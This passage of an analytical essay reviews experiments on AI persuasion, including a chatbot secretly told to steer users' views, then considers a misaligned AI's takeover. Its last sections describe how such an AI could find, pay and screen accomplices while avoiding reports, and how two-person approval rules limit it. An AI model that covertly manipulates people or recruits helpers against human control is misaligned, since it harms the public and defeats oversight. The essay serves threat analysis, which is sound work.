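Early comparisons between AI and people gave mixed results. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 knew basic facts about its opponent, such as age and politics, the odds that the opponent would agree with it more strongly afterwards were 81 per cent higher than in a debate between two people. Without those facts, GPT-4 was not significantly more persuasive than a person. The article originally reported that GPT-4 was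 also significantly more persuasive with the facts than without them. Salvi and colleagues corrected this in September 2026 because the difference could have been due to chance, so their result no longer conflicts with the small effect in the British study.

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, came closer to testing the prediction about self-interest. They recruited 1,242 people and paid some of them for correct answers in a quiz. A persuader, either Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money for succeeding, argued for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others. Accuracy was 70 per cent among people who took the quiz alone, 62 per cent when a human argued for the wrong answer, and 55 per cent when Claude did.

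Claude therefore cost quiz takers more money than the human persuaders did, although the sums were small and the human persuaders had no special training. Its advantage also shrank as the quiz takers gained practice, starting at about 13 points and falling by roughly a point with each question. After quiz takers had confidently rejected one of its wrong answers, they followed its advice 60 per cent of the time instead of 73 per cent. A second model, DeepSeek v3, was better than people only at deception. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no consistent difference in persuasiveness between AI and people across the studies published by then.

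*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) describes a much harder test. It compared newer models with several groups of people, including debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. In a second round, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place.

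| Human persuaders | Average shift in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional charity canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

No human persuader in the first two experiments was demonstrably better than the AI. But when the researchers made the AI write at human speed, with messages of about 50 words instead of nearly 300, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

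Narayanan and Kapoor were therefore wrong to treat speed as irrelevant, at least for persuasion in writing. The tie at equal speed fits their view that trained people are near a limit, but it would also fit if models are still improving and the tie is temporary. Either way, people can't type 300 sensible words in a second, so the AI keeps its advantage wherever the person it is trying to persuade is willing to read that much.

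When the researchers contacted participants again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. Persuading someone briefly could be enough to get a vote or a signature, but a conspirator who changes his mind back after a few months endangers the conspiracy.

### Persuasion in ordinary use

In all these experiments, the researchers paid people to have the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied a chatbot that had to find its own opportunities to persuade people. They built a general-purpose chatbot and gave it to 3,160 American voters. After four weeks, they secretly instructed it to argue against some users' views of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject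 came up naturally.

After eight weeks, this had moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. A single conversation in which a chatbot argued openly moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about a payment of $1,500 a month, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

The main obstacle was a lack of opportunities. The chatbot raised basic income in only 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the people it was supposed to influence never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news to encourage the subject. People whose habits led to more openings for the chatbot heard over twice as many arguments but changed their views no more than others did. Users also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

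Velez and colleagues had told the chatbot to be restrained and had not trained it specifically to persuade, so a determined company or AI might persuade more effectively. Still, the result makes it doubtful that an AI could quietly talk a whole population into accepting its rule.

A forum essay, *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, argues that influence would come through trust instead. On this view, people would have good reasons to follow a capable AI's advice, and the danger is that they wouldn't notice when one piece of it was wrong. An official who consults an AI about every decision gives it far more chances to mislead than a user who asks for recipes. The quiz results suggest that people become wary once they catch an AI misleading them, but they often don't catch it. In the experiments with debaters, the share of a persuader's claims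 that were false was almost unrelated to whether people thought it had lied.

### From opinions to actions

Changing someone's opinion doesn't necessarily change what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults, in which AI models asked people to sign real petitions with their name and email address. Talking to the AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in one experiment and 19.7 points in the other.

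Different versions of the AI were best at changing opinions and at getting signatures, and the correlation between the two effects across 15 combinations of model and method was only 0.05. Supplying facts was among the best ways to change opinions but the least effective way to get signatures. Planning the next step with the person, or asking for a small commitment first, produced more signatures. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did.

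The experiment with charity canvassers shows that AI can also persuade people to give money. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence, even though the canvassers' firm had been raising money for that charity for seven years.

Even so, giving 21 pence to a children's charity is very different from committing treason. Nobody has tested whether AI can persuade people to risk prison or death, and no ethics committee would allow such a test. The nearest evidence comes from experiments in which a human gave the orders. In the early 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram found that 26 of 40 men would obey an experimenter who told them to give a stranger what they believed were electric shocks of up to 450 volts. Ordinary people will evidently do terrible things for someone who seems to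 have authority, but Milgram's volunteers risked little themselves, and the experimenter was in the room with them.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction therefore remains unsettled. AI has overtaken trained people at changing opinions in writing and at raising small donations, which weakens the general idea that people are already close to the limit of persuasion. AI has not shown the same advantage when agreeing would require a large sacrifice.

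### Finding and paying accomplices

An AI might not need to change people's minds to get their help. In 1985 Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer with heavy debts, walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington and offered to sell secrets. He eventually received more than $2 million, and the Soviet Union did not have to persuade him that betraying his country was right. The petition results also suggest this, since people who already agreed were the easiest to get to act.

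Limits on how far the average person can be persuaded are therefore poor protection against a plan that needs only a few helpers. An AI could look for people who are greedy, resentful or already convinced that machines should rule. It could pay for help with money it had earned or stolen, or offer an ambitious officer the kind of bargain Clive offered Mir Jafar. Many of its helpers would not need to know about the plan. A courier who delivers a parcel and an electrician who wires a warehouse are acting in their own interest, and each sees only a harmless job.

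The difficulty is finding willing people without alerting everyone else. Suppose an AI needs ten knowing accomplices and one person in a thousand would agree. It would have to approach about 10,000 people, and if one in a hundred of those who refused reported it, the authorities would receive about 100 reports. If better persuasion or better selection raised the share who agreed to one in a hundred, the AI would have to approach only about 1,000 people and there would be about ten reports, which might still be too many. So even an AI that mostly relies on money would benefit from skill at persuasion and from private information about whom to ask.

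Selection also fails when a plan needs one particular person, such as the commander of the capital's garrison. Organisations can use this by requiring two people to approve a dangerous action, as nuclear forces do for a launch. If an AI had a 5 per cent chance of winning over each person, and their decisions were independent, it would have a 1 in 400 chance of winning over both. The rule works best when very few people are authorised to approve the action, because the AI then can't keep searching for a more willing pair.
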